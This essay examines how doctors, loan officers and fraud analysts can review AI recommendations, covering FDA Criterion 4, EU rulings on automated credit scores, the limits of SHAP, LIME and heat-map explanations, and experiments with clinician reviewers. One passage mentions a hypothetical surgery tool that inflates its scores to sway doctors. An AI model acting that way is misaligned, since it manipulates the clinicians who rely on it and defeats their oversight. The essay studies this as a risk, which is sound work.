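Another failing example suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published a summary of its performance. But doctors can't tell which facts in the record it uses, whether the developer kept the training and test data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. (Whether the weights of a model's inputs can show that last point reliably is a further problem.)

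The FDA's list does not explicitly include how a system weights outcomes. The developers of both antibiotic systems could supply all five items without revealing that one hospital multiplies a missed infection by 20 and the other by five. A developer could mention this under "method", and according to the guidance, a clear account of how the software prioritises its recommendations would help. But the weighting should be listed separately, because it is the part of the basis that doctors are best placed to dispute.

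Software may also show the reviewer only one option. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the 2022 version of the guidance expected software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Developers then don't have to add bad options to fill out a list, but a doctor who sees one option may not know which others the developer ruled out.

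### Urgent decisions and information overload

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet Criterion 4, because the FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. A program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble may avoid the device rules, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

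The guidance adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice. This weakens the claim about bias more than it weakens the exclusion, because a doctor with 30 seconds to act, biased or not, can't read a study report. The exclusion still allows sepsis alarms, but the FDA oversees them as devices, so the safeguard doesn't depend on a doctor's review at the bedside.

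Too much information can make a recommendation as hard to review as too little. If the cancer program drew on 12 studies and each report was ten pages long, an oncologist would have 120 pages to read before choosing a drug. The guidance therefore advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available. The first screen might show the ranked drugs, the closest study and any missing test results, with links to the full reports. But developers have to decide what is most relevant, and they can't always foresee which fact would change a particular doctor's mind.

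### Testing the case for independent review

Criterion 4 depends on an argument that the guidance never sets out in full:

1. The software can present its basis in terms that a professional understands.
2. The professional has time to review it.
3. Reviewing the basis exposes errors in the recommendation.
4. Therefore the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The first premise is easy to accept for software that applies published guidelines. In one of the FDA's examples of software that passes, a program lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria. A doctor could do the same matching by hand. But nobody can retrace by hand how a model combines hundreds of values. Doctors can't retrace most laboratory tests either, and they sensibly trust them because of the evidence behind them. When they do, though, they are relying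 on the test's record, not independently reviewing one result.

The defender's better reply is that the premise sets a condition for exemption. Software that can't present the basis for its recommendations fails Criterion 4, so the FDA can regulate it as a device. On this reading, the first premise holds for all properly exempt software, but much complex machine learning would not be exempt.

Doctors may not have time to review even the recommendations that aren't urgent. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day and gets two recommendations for each would need two and a half hours to spend three minutes on every recommendation. But much of the basis is the same for every patient. A doctor can study the software's intended use, method and validation once, then spend perhaps 30 seconds per recommendation on the patient's own data, which takes 25 minutes a day. The second premise then holds, provided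 somebody tells doctors when the intended use, method or validation changes. This also suggests that the FDA's exclusion of urgent software is broader than the argument requires, since a doctor could study a sepsis alarm's method in advance.

The third premise is the weakest. A reviewer can spot a blood result that belongs to another patient, a missing allergy or a patient much older than anyone in the studies, but can't spot that a model slightly overstates the risk for one group of patients, because no single case looks wrong. Finding that error requires counting outcomes over many cases.

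Reviewers also reject good advice. Suppose software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and doctors reject half of the 100 wrong recommendations but also a tenth of the right ones. If rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to a right decision, and rejecting a right one always leads to a wrong decision, wrong decisions rise from 100 to 140, made up of 50 missed errors and 90 rejected correct recommendations. A defender can answer that doctors who understand the basis for a recommendation will reject fewer good ones. If they rejected only 2% of the good ones and still caught half the errors, the total would fall to 68. Whether review helps therefore depends on how well doctors can tell good advice from bad, and the argument assumes they can do this well enough.

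Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a doctor who can review the basis may not do so. The legal test depends on what the software is intended for, so software can qualify even if its users follow it blindly. The FDA says that developers may in some cases need usability testing, but it doesn't ask them to measure reliance. A defender of the law can fairly say that a law about devices can only govern the software, and that doctors' conduct should be left to professional standards.

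Relying primarily on software isn't always a mistake. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment would have done better by always following the AI.

### What intensive care doctors used

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied which kinds of AI information influence doctors' reasoning. They first observed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while deciding how to treat four complicated sepsis patients from real hospital records. Each physician had AI information for three of the patients and none for the fourth. A model found similar past patients, and the researchers used those patients' records to produce eight kinds of information:

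| Information | Observed influence on reasoning |
|---|---|
| Features that the patient shares with similar patients | None |
| Features that are unusual among similar patients | Doctors looked for more evidence and revised their assessment |
| Risk of an outcome | A high or low risk could raise confidence, and a moderate one prompted doctors to gather information |
| Difference in risk between treatment plans | Helped doctors choose between plans, or doubt their own |
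| How often other clinicians took an action | Reassured doctors or made them reconsider |
| Whether most clinicians took the same action | Settled some choices, and showed when there was no single right answer |
| Mention of a plan | Doctors considered the plan |
| Recommended plan | Doctors accepted, adapted or rejected it |

Merely naming a treatment made doctors much more likely to consider it. One patient had received a lot of fluid and was having increasing trouble with oxygen. Of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, 12 considered them and nine prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered diuretics.

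For another patient, the screen flagged a history of heart valve disease, but the latest scan showed no current disease. The flag was useful because it led four of the five doctors who saw it to spend extra time resolving the contradiction. They concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the AI would have suggested.

Doctors rarely accepted advice that conflicted with their own first assessment. All six who saw a recommendation to reduce one patient's blood pressure drugs followed it, but most participants were already inclined to do so. Seeing what other clinicians had done could be more unsettling. One doctor who planned to stop fluids and give diuretics saw that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another plan.

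Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure the quality of decisions, so the study doesn't show that any of this improved treatment. Only five or six doctors saw each display for each patient, and most displays combined several kinds of information, so the effect of any one kind is hard to isolate. The displays also didn't vary how much doctors learned about the model's method or validation, which make up much of the FDA's list. The list also includes unexpected input values, which resemble the unusual features that made doctors look again.

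Doctors disagreed about which outcome the AI should predict. One thought it should predict death, because nothing else matters if the patient dies. Another thought mainly about getting patients off blood pressure drugs. A recommendation that minimises predicted deaths therefore includes a value judgement that some of its users don't share.

In complex cases, participants most wanted what one called "true data", concrete statistics on relevant patients instead of broad recommendations. Such statistics need careful interpretation. For two of the patients, the AI's figures favoured giving neither fluids nor blood pressure drugs, and many doctors disagreed. The figures probably favoured this because past patients who received neither were less ill to begin with. Counts of similar patients can look like trial results, but nobody assigned those patients to treatments at random, and a screen that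 shows the counts should include this warning.

### Specifications for the whole product

Cen and colleagues propose that AI products come with specifications, just as electronic devices come with instructions and warnings. Their six suggested items overlap with the FDA's list and with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, but each includes items that the others omit.

| Information | Criterion 4 | Cen and colleagues |
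|---|---|---|
| Intended users and cases | Yes | Not listed |
| Inputs and their meaning | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs and their meaning | Not listed | Yes |
| Data behind the system | Yes | Yes |
| Main modules | Not listed | Yes |
| How the system produces its output, such as what it optimises | General summary | Yes |
| Validation results | Yes | Not listed |
| Facts and gaps in the individual case | Yes | Not listed |
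| An alert at every change or update | Not listed | Yes |

The most valuable addition may be a description of what the system optimises. Cen and colleagues think users of the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness might have found and corrected its bias early if they had had detailed specifications. An honest specification would also expose their hypothetical surgery tool, which inflates its scores, because it would have to include influencing the doctor as part of the aim.

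The six items describe the product, so a doctor can't learn from them that this patient's potassium result is missing. Cen and colleagues also accept that their list isn't exhaustive, won't suit every setting and may not help people much if they lack the background to understand it.

The United States tried something similar and abandoned it. From January 2025, federally certified health record software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", including who paid for the tool, its known risks, its training data and how well it performed (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*). In a letter about the plan to remove these "model cards", the California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. The government finalised their removal in October 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in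 Health IT Compliance*).

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the responsible agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. That reason is weak by itself, because a label that doctors seldom open may still help the hospital staff who choose a tool and set its threshold. Criterion 4 is a separate rule, so developers who want the FDA's exemption still have to make the basis for their software's recommendations reviewable.

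### When a score counts as the decision

European courts have approached the same problem from the perspective of the person a score affects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies could seemingly avoid this rule by having one firm calculate a score and another act on it.

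In a case before the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU (2023) rejected that argument, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

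The Court worried mainly about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the customer. The bank might have to, but it generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Reviewers are in the same position as the bank when a provider gives them a score without its basis. Under the ruling, an agency may produce such a score only if one of the GDPR's exceptions applies, such as explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards.

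A refusal based on a score therefore isn't a human decision just because a bank employee issues it. The Court gave no figure for what counts as "strongly". A high rate of agreement between officers and the score suggests strong reliance but doesn't prove it, since both may reflect the same unpaid debts. A bank could test this by having officers judge a sample of files before they see the scores. If officers who disagree with the score nearly always switch to match it, the score is probably determining the decision.

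This test differs from the American one because Criterion 4 concerns what the software is intended for, while the CJEU looked at what banks do with the score. A lending tool could give a full and readable basis for its score and still make the decision, if nobody at the bank ever departs from the score. However, the ruling concerned a score that one company passes to another, so it doesn't directly settle the position of a bank that scores its own customers. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, an account by the digital rights group EDRi, a draft compromise among member states did not include a proposal to weaken the GDPR rule.

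In a second case, the explanation did not match the result. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The firm told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". But the judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, records that the information she received, including a score, showed very good credit standing.

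The CJEU ruled in 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the firm might say that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. If a firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

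The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story written afterwards, but customers can't easily tell whether they have been given one. An expert whom the Austrian court consulted would have required the firm to give the customer the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation. The EU Court did not make these three items a minimum requirement. An explanation short enough for her to understand may therefore be too short for her to verify, and a reviewer at the phone company who received the same explanation would have the same difficulty.

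## Feature attribution and its limits

Someone refused a phone contract because of an automated score will want to know which of her data were responsible. Feature attribution methods help answer this question by dividing a model's output among its inputs, or features, and giving each one a number. The "main factors" line under a fraud score usually comes from one of these methods. The numbers are calculated from the model, unlike the reasons a language model writes for its own answers, but reviewers can easily take them to mean more than they do.

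### Shapley values

Suppose a fraud tool uses only two features, a recent change of address (A) and a bank account shared with another claimant (B). It puts the risk of fraud at 10% for a claimant with neither feature, 20% for one with A alone, 10% for one with B alone, and 40% for one with both. Having both features therefore adds 30 percentage points, but there is no obvious way to divide them between A and B, because 20 of them appear only when the two features occur together.

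In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a team earns among its members. Applying it to a model means adding the features one at a time in every possible order, noting how much the output changes as each one enters, and averaging each feature's changes.

| Order | Change when A enters | Change when B enters |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
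| B, then A | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

So A receives 20 points and B receives 10. For a model with d features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, S is a set of other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The sum covers every possible S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this share is one half for each set.

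"A contributed 20 points" means that A raises the output by 20 points on average over these orders, starting from a claimant with neither feature. Without A, this claimant's risk score would be 30 points lower, not 20, because a claimant with only B scores 10%. A change of address adds 10 points for claimants without a shared account and 30 for claimants with one, so it never moves this tool's output by 20 points.

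This matters to an officer who knows that the claimant moved because of a fire and wants to set the move aside. Subtracting A's 20 points from 40% leaves 20%, but the tool would give 10% without the move. The subtraction would be right for a second tool that scored the four kinds of claimant at 10%, 30%, 20% and 40%. That tool would give this claimant the same score and the same attributions, 20 and 10, so the officer can't tell from the screen which tool is in use.

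Shapley values are popular because they are the only attributions with all four properties listed in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). The attributions for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. Features with identical effects get identical attributions. A feature that never changes the output gets zero. If a model is the sum of two smaller models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. These rules are sensible for dividing a total fairly, but an officer who wants to set a fact aside has a different task.

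Exact calculation is rarely practical, because a model with 20 features has more than a million sets of features and no known method is fast for every model. Most software therefore uses SHAP, a family of techniques introduced by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017. One version runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits an equation to the results. Another, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to avoid going through every set, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains.

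### LIME and heat maps

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) doesn't divide up a total. It estimates how the output changes near one case:

1. Make many copies of the case with small random changes to its features.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Fit a simple linear equation that predicts the model's outputs from the features, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.
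4. Report the equation's coefficients.

A LIME coefficient of 3 for missed payments means that, among cases much like this one, each additional missed payment raises the model's output by about 3 points. The coefficient depends on how much LIME randomly changes the copies of the case. Suppose a model's output jumps by 30 points at the fourth missed payment and is flat elsewhere. For someone with one missed payment, LIME will show no effect if the copies differ by one payment and a large effect if they differ by five.

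For images, the result is usually a heat map, a coloured overlay on the regions that influenced the output. Grad-CAM was the most common method in the 51 studies that Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* For a chest X-ray, it works like this:

1. Run the X-ray through the network. The last of its image-processing layers produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where the network found a certain visual pattern.
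2. Calculate how much the score for pneumonia would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly, and use that as the grid's weight.
3. Add up the weighted grids and keep only the positive values.
4. Stretch the result to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

The grid may have only seven cells on each side, so each cell covers 2% of the image. The smooth outline on the screen comes from stretching the grid to fit the image and doesn't show where a lesion's edge is. Occlusion, a simpler method, hides one patch of the image at a time and colours each patch by how much the score changes.

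Both kinds of map show which part of the image affected the score, but not what in that part affected it. A warm-coloured patch over the heart could reflect an enlarged heart or a pacemaker. A radiologist who sees colour in the expected place therefore has only weak evidence that the model found the expected sign.

### The choice of baseline

In the two-feature example, leaving out the change of address meant treating the claimant as someone who hadn't moved. A patient's age can't be left out this way, because every patient has an age. SHAP instead substitutes ages from other cases, called background data, and averages the model's outputs.

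When an attribution method compares a patient with other patients, the result depends on who those other patients are. Suppose a readmission tool adds one point of risk for each year of age. For a patient of 60, age receives +20 points if the comparison group averages 40, and −10 if the group comes from a geriatric ward and averages 70. Both numbers are correct. A doctor who sees "age: −10" might think that being 60 protects this patient, but it means only that the patient is younger than the group's average. An attribution therefore needs a stated reference population, as a lab test's normal range does.

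Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compare eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in how they replace the value of a feature left out of the calculation. Some use a fixed value such as zero or the average, some draw values from real cases, and some draw only from cases that resemble the one being explained or that received a particular output.

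Other methods have the same difficulty. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a baseline case to the actual one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tried it with two baselines and got different results. They note that nobody can tell in advance which baseline suits a task without strong knowledge of the model.

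### Correlated features

Suppose every claimant who moves also gets a new landlord, and the model uses the move but ignores the landlord. The average output is 10%, and a claimant with both features scores 40%. If SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones, it assigns the whole 30-point difference to the move. If it fills them in consistently with the known ones, a new landlord implies a move, so SHAP assigns 15 points to each feature.

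The first approach describes the model faithfully, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that only this approach guarantees an attribution of zero for a feature the model ignores. But it does so by running the model on claimants who have moved and kept the same landlord. The data contains no such claimants, so nobody knows whether the model's outputs for them make sense. The second approach uses only realistic claimants, but officers would see 15 points beside a feature the model never uses.

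An attribution of zero for race under the first approach would not show that a model is unbiased either. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, but it understated how ill Black patients were.

When features are correlated, equally accurate models can also rely on different ones. One lending model might use income and another rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the other, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and rent first for the other, so it changes when a bank retrains its model. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features tied.

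The paper recommends averaging over many models and accepting the tie. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one correlated group, and recommends a related solution, attributing the output to groups of features. A loan officer learns less from "Household finances: +15" than from separate figures for income and rent, but the combined figure is less likely to change at the next update.

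### Disagreement and instability

*Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) points out that different attribution methods give the same result if each feature's effect is independent of the others. When features interact, the methods can give different results. In the two-feature fraud tool, removing each feature in turn from the full case gives A 30 points and B, the shared bank account, 20. Adding each one to an empty case gives A 10 points and B 0. Shapley values give A 20 points and B 10. An officer who moved between offices that use different methods might therefore see the shared bank account rated at 0, 10 or 20 points for the same claimant and the same model, without any error, so the screen should name the method.

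Running SHAP twice on the same decision can also give different answers, because it usually relies on random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit model that refuses a loan, with high confidence, to an applicant called Alice. In one SHAP run, the top three factors were the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run with the same model and application, they were her savings, her checking account and her credit history. Alice would have received completely different advice about what to improve, depending on the run.

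Hwang and colleagues tested four datasets and several kinds of model, each with five random background samples of 100 cases, a size SHAP's tutorials commonly use. Large changes in feature ranking were widespread, even for predictions made with high confidence. These changes were easy to miss because the top feature could change while the attribution values changed only a little overall. Replacing the background cases with a few typical ones made the results more repeatable. But those results could differ sharply from results based on all the training data, so a repeatable attribution may still be a poor estimate.

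Rerunning the explanation is quick enough for a single contested case. In one of their tests, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case. Five runs for Alice would take under a minute, and a factor that ranked first in only two of them would be a poor reason to reject her application.

### What moves the model and what causes the outcome

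Even a stable attribution describes the model, not the world. In Lengerich and colleagues' pneumonia records, patients with asthma had lower odds of death, probably because of the treatment they received. A model trained on those records would predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. An attribution showing this would be accurate, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

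Advice to applicants has the same weakness. Suppose "existing credit lines" raised Alice's risk score. Closing one may lower the score, but it doesn't make her any more able to repay. The number of credit lines may have stood in for something else in the training data, such as past financial trouble, which closing an account can't undo. Finding out what would change her actual risk requires evidence about causes, such as a trial or a careful comparison of similar borrowers.

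### What the impossibility theorems prove

Attributions can also mislead a reviewer who only wants to know how the model behaves. Suppose a tool uses two other features, C and D, and all four combinations of their values are equally common in the background data.

| | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| Without C | 40% | 0% |
| With C | 10% | 10% |

A claimant with both features scores 10%, and the average score is 15%. C lowers the output from 15% to 10% when it enters first and raises it from 5% to 10% when it enters second. These changes cancel, so C's SHAP value is zero, while D's is −5 percentage points. Yet without C this claimant's score would fall to 0%, and without D it wouldn't change. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) discusses cases like this, where one feature is enough to determine the output but SHAP values are still misleading about which features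 matter.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They consider someone who sees only an attribution and wants to know how the model would respond to a change in one feature, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower a loan score. Their main theorem covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference from the baseline and which handles independent effects separately. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. For any rule that such a person might use to read the attribution,

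specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that recognises a rising response with a sensitivity of 80% can therefore have a specificity of at most 20%. Ignoring the attribution and randomly answering "rising" 80% of the time would do equally well.

The proof shows how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the case and any chosen attribution. The attribution also depends on the model's outputs for background cases further away, so changing those outputs can produce any attribution without changing how the model responds near the case.

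The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the case and that some of the background data lie outside the range of changes considered. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks generally are. Finally, it assumes that the reader knows nothing else about the model or how its developers trained it.

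The theorem also requires a rule to work for every model in the family, so a rule fails if even one pair of models has the same attribution and opposite behaviour. The theorem does not show that attributions usually mislead about the models people train in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for one family of very simple formulas, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the attributions against the networks' real responses to small changes in the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which measure only the slope at the case itself, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

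Some ways of learning how a model behaves still work despite these results. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient is reliable for extremely small changes. Anyone with access to the model can also change the input and run it again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. The test would have no false alarms and a sensitivity above 90%.

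A general question takes many runs to answer, but a reviewer usually has a specific one. The officer needs only one run to learn what the fraud tool would output for this claimant without the change of address. The answer holds only for that change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that knowing the model's label for one altered case doesn't by itself allow conclusions about any other.

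### Sanity checks for heat maps

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two tests of heat maps that Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The first replaces a trained network's internal values with random ones. The second trains the network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can't learn any true connection between the images and their labels. If a heat map reflects what the network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests. Maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, did not depend on what the network had learned, so a doctor could have seen a sharp, plausible map that carried no information about the model.

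Researchers still use the first test, though later work has found shortcomings in it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges these shortcomings and applies the test to its own new methods. One of these methods, SplitLRP, produced almost the same maps after a network's last three layers were randomised, with similarity scores of 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 means identical. Plain gradient maps scored between 0.19 and 0.42.

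Passing the test doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map can change when the model changes and still misdescribe both versions. Plain gradients did well in the test but were no better than guessing on images in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. Researchers have since worked harder to find out whether people learn anything from the maps.

### Experiments with reviewers

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created a task with a known correct explanation. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map marked this stretch, with an accuracy that varied by group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves.

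| Overlap between heat map and correct stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 63% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a map that was 30% out of place was almost useless. Even with perfect maps, some participants predicted very well while others stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern the AI used. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their performance only when the maps were fully correct, which suggests that people with poor maps could not tell how little they had learned. The task was deliberately meaningless, though, and a radiologist who knows what pneumonia looks like might notice a misplaced map.

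*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023, JAMA) reports a randomised experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged whether described patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

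| AI output shown | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 points |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have exposed the biased models. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice. The clinicians' accuracy fell mainly because they more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have, which lowered their specificity.

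When predictions were biased, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with explanations than without them, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations could therefore have undone more than half of the damage from the biased predictions, or done slight harm. But the difference was nearly as large with the standard model, at 1.5 points, so there is little sign that explanations helped clinicians recognise bad advice in particular. The experiment took place in an online survey, and clinicians with more training in reading such maps might do better.

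Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested Shapley-value explanations in fraud review. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional analysts, who saw a risk score either alone or with one of eight versions of the explanation. No version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from some version, though nothing in the results suggests a benefit large enough to justify the added confidence. The usual technical measures of a good explanation did not predict which ones people would find clear. Reviewers tended to be more confident when explanations spread the credit over more features, which designers usually avoid.

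The broader literature seems more favourable. Of the 34 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions, 23 reported improvement. But most studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

Some of the reported benefit also comes from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The review counts the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results, but the 0.8-point gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. When 45 emergency physicians used a tool with Grad-CAM maps in their actual work, they did not change their diagnoses.

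An explanation can also look helpful just because it persuades. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but all the AI advice in the study was correct, so anything that made clinicians agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy. Only six studies in the review directly tested whether explanations protect people from wrong advice. Two found a benefit, both with displays designed to make clinicians think again, and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where it had deliberately been made to give wrong advice.

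Attributions may be more useful in a display that lets reviewers investigate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a tool that listed influential features and let them open the patient's measurements over time for each one. The clinicians' workload fell and their confidence rose, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians used the list to challenge the AI, while junior ones mostly used it to organise their own analysis. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in accuracy, and it can't separate the list's effect from that of the tool's other displays.

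### The case for attributions as a developer's tool

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this evidence and still find the methods useful, because developers look at many cases and can test what they find. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) cites the view that current explanation methods are better regarded as tools for developers and auditors than for clinicians. The paper's example is a model with 301 rules that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Body mass index had the most influence across all the rules, as medical knowledge would suggest. If the hospital's name had been the top factor, the developers would have known where to look for a fault.

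The example with C and D shows why it helps to compare attributions across many cases. C receives zero for a claimant with both features, −10 for a claimant with C alone, and +10 for a claimant with neither. An officer who sees only the first claimant's file could conclude that the tool ignores C, but a developer with all the files would see that the tool uses it.

A clinician who sees a single heat map centred on bone may put it down to chance, but a developer who sees the same pattern in most of 500 X-rays has good reason to suspect that the model relies on bone. The developer can test this by covering the bones, running the model again and checking whether its predictions change. The attribution only has to suggest a good test, so it can be wrong fairly often and still save time. The draft rules for medicine factories fit this use because they call for attributions during testing.

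Looking at more cases doesn't remove systematic errors. A heat map method that fails the 2018 tests will be uninformative for all 500 X-rays, and a badly chosen baseline will distort every case. Developers can also miss a fault that no attribution highlights. They still need to measure the model's errors directly for each group and site.

### Questions an attribution can answer

Reviewers will go on seeing attributions, and some of their questions suit the method better than others.

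| Reviewer's question | What an attribution offers |
|---|---|
| Which inputs should I check for mistakes first? | A reasonable starting order |
| Does the model use this fact? | A SHAP value that stays clearly above or below zero over several runs shows that it does, if the method fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. A value of zero settles nothing |
| Why does this case score higher than others? | One way of dividing the difference, relative to a stated baseline |
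| What would the score be without this fact? | No reliable answer. Run the model again |
| Is the score right? | No answer. Check the tool's record and the rest of the file |
| Would changing this fact prevent the outcome? | No answer. Look for evidence about causes |

The first question may be the most valuable. If software recommends antibiotics because of a white cell count that belongs to another patient, an attribution that ranks the count first gives the doctor a reason to check it, which can reveal the mix-up in the record. The attribution can be useful in this way even if it isn't exact.

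An organisation can test whether its reviewers take in attributions by occasionally showing them wrong ones in a trial. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which physicians chose insulin doses for ten cases without knowing that the explanations had been randomly shuffled. If reviewers' decisions and confidence don't change, the content of the explanations isn't informing them.

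A button that reruns the tool without the change of address would be the most useful addition to the screen for the officer whose claimant moved because of a fire. The rerun would show 10%, whereas subtracting the attribution gave 20%. The officer would still have to judge whether 10% is right for someone who moved for that reason.

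## Cited sources and stated reasons in generated recommendations

A written recommendation usually comes with citations and reasons instead of attributions. These look easier to check, because a reviewer can open a source or follow an argument. Suppose a hospital's language model recommends antibiotic A, at half the usual dose for five days, for a patient with pneumonia and weak kidneys. Its text makes five claims:

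| Claim | Source cited | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic A works against the likely bacteria | Treatment guideline | Support for the claim |
| Half the usual dose is safe for weak kidneys | Clinical trial | Only patients with healthy kidneys |
| Few local bacteria resist antibiotic A | Laboratory report | Support for the claim |
| Five days of treatment are enough | Review of trials | Support for the claim |
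| Antibiotic A is safe with the patient's other medicines | None | |

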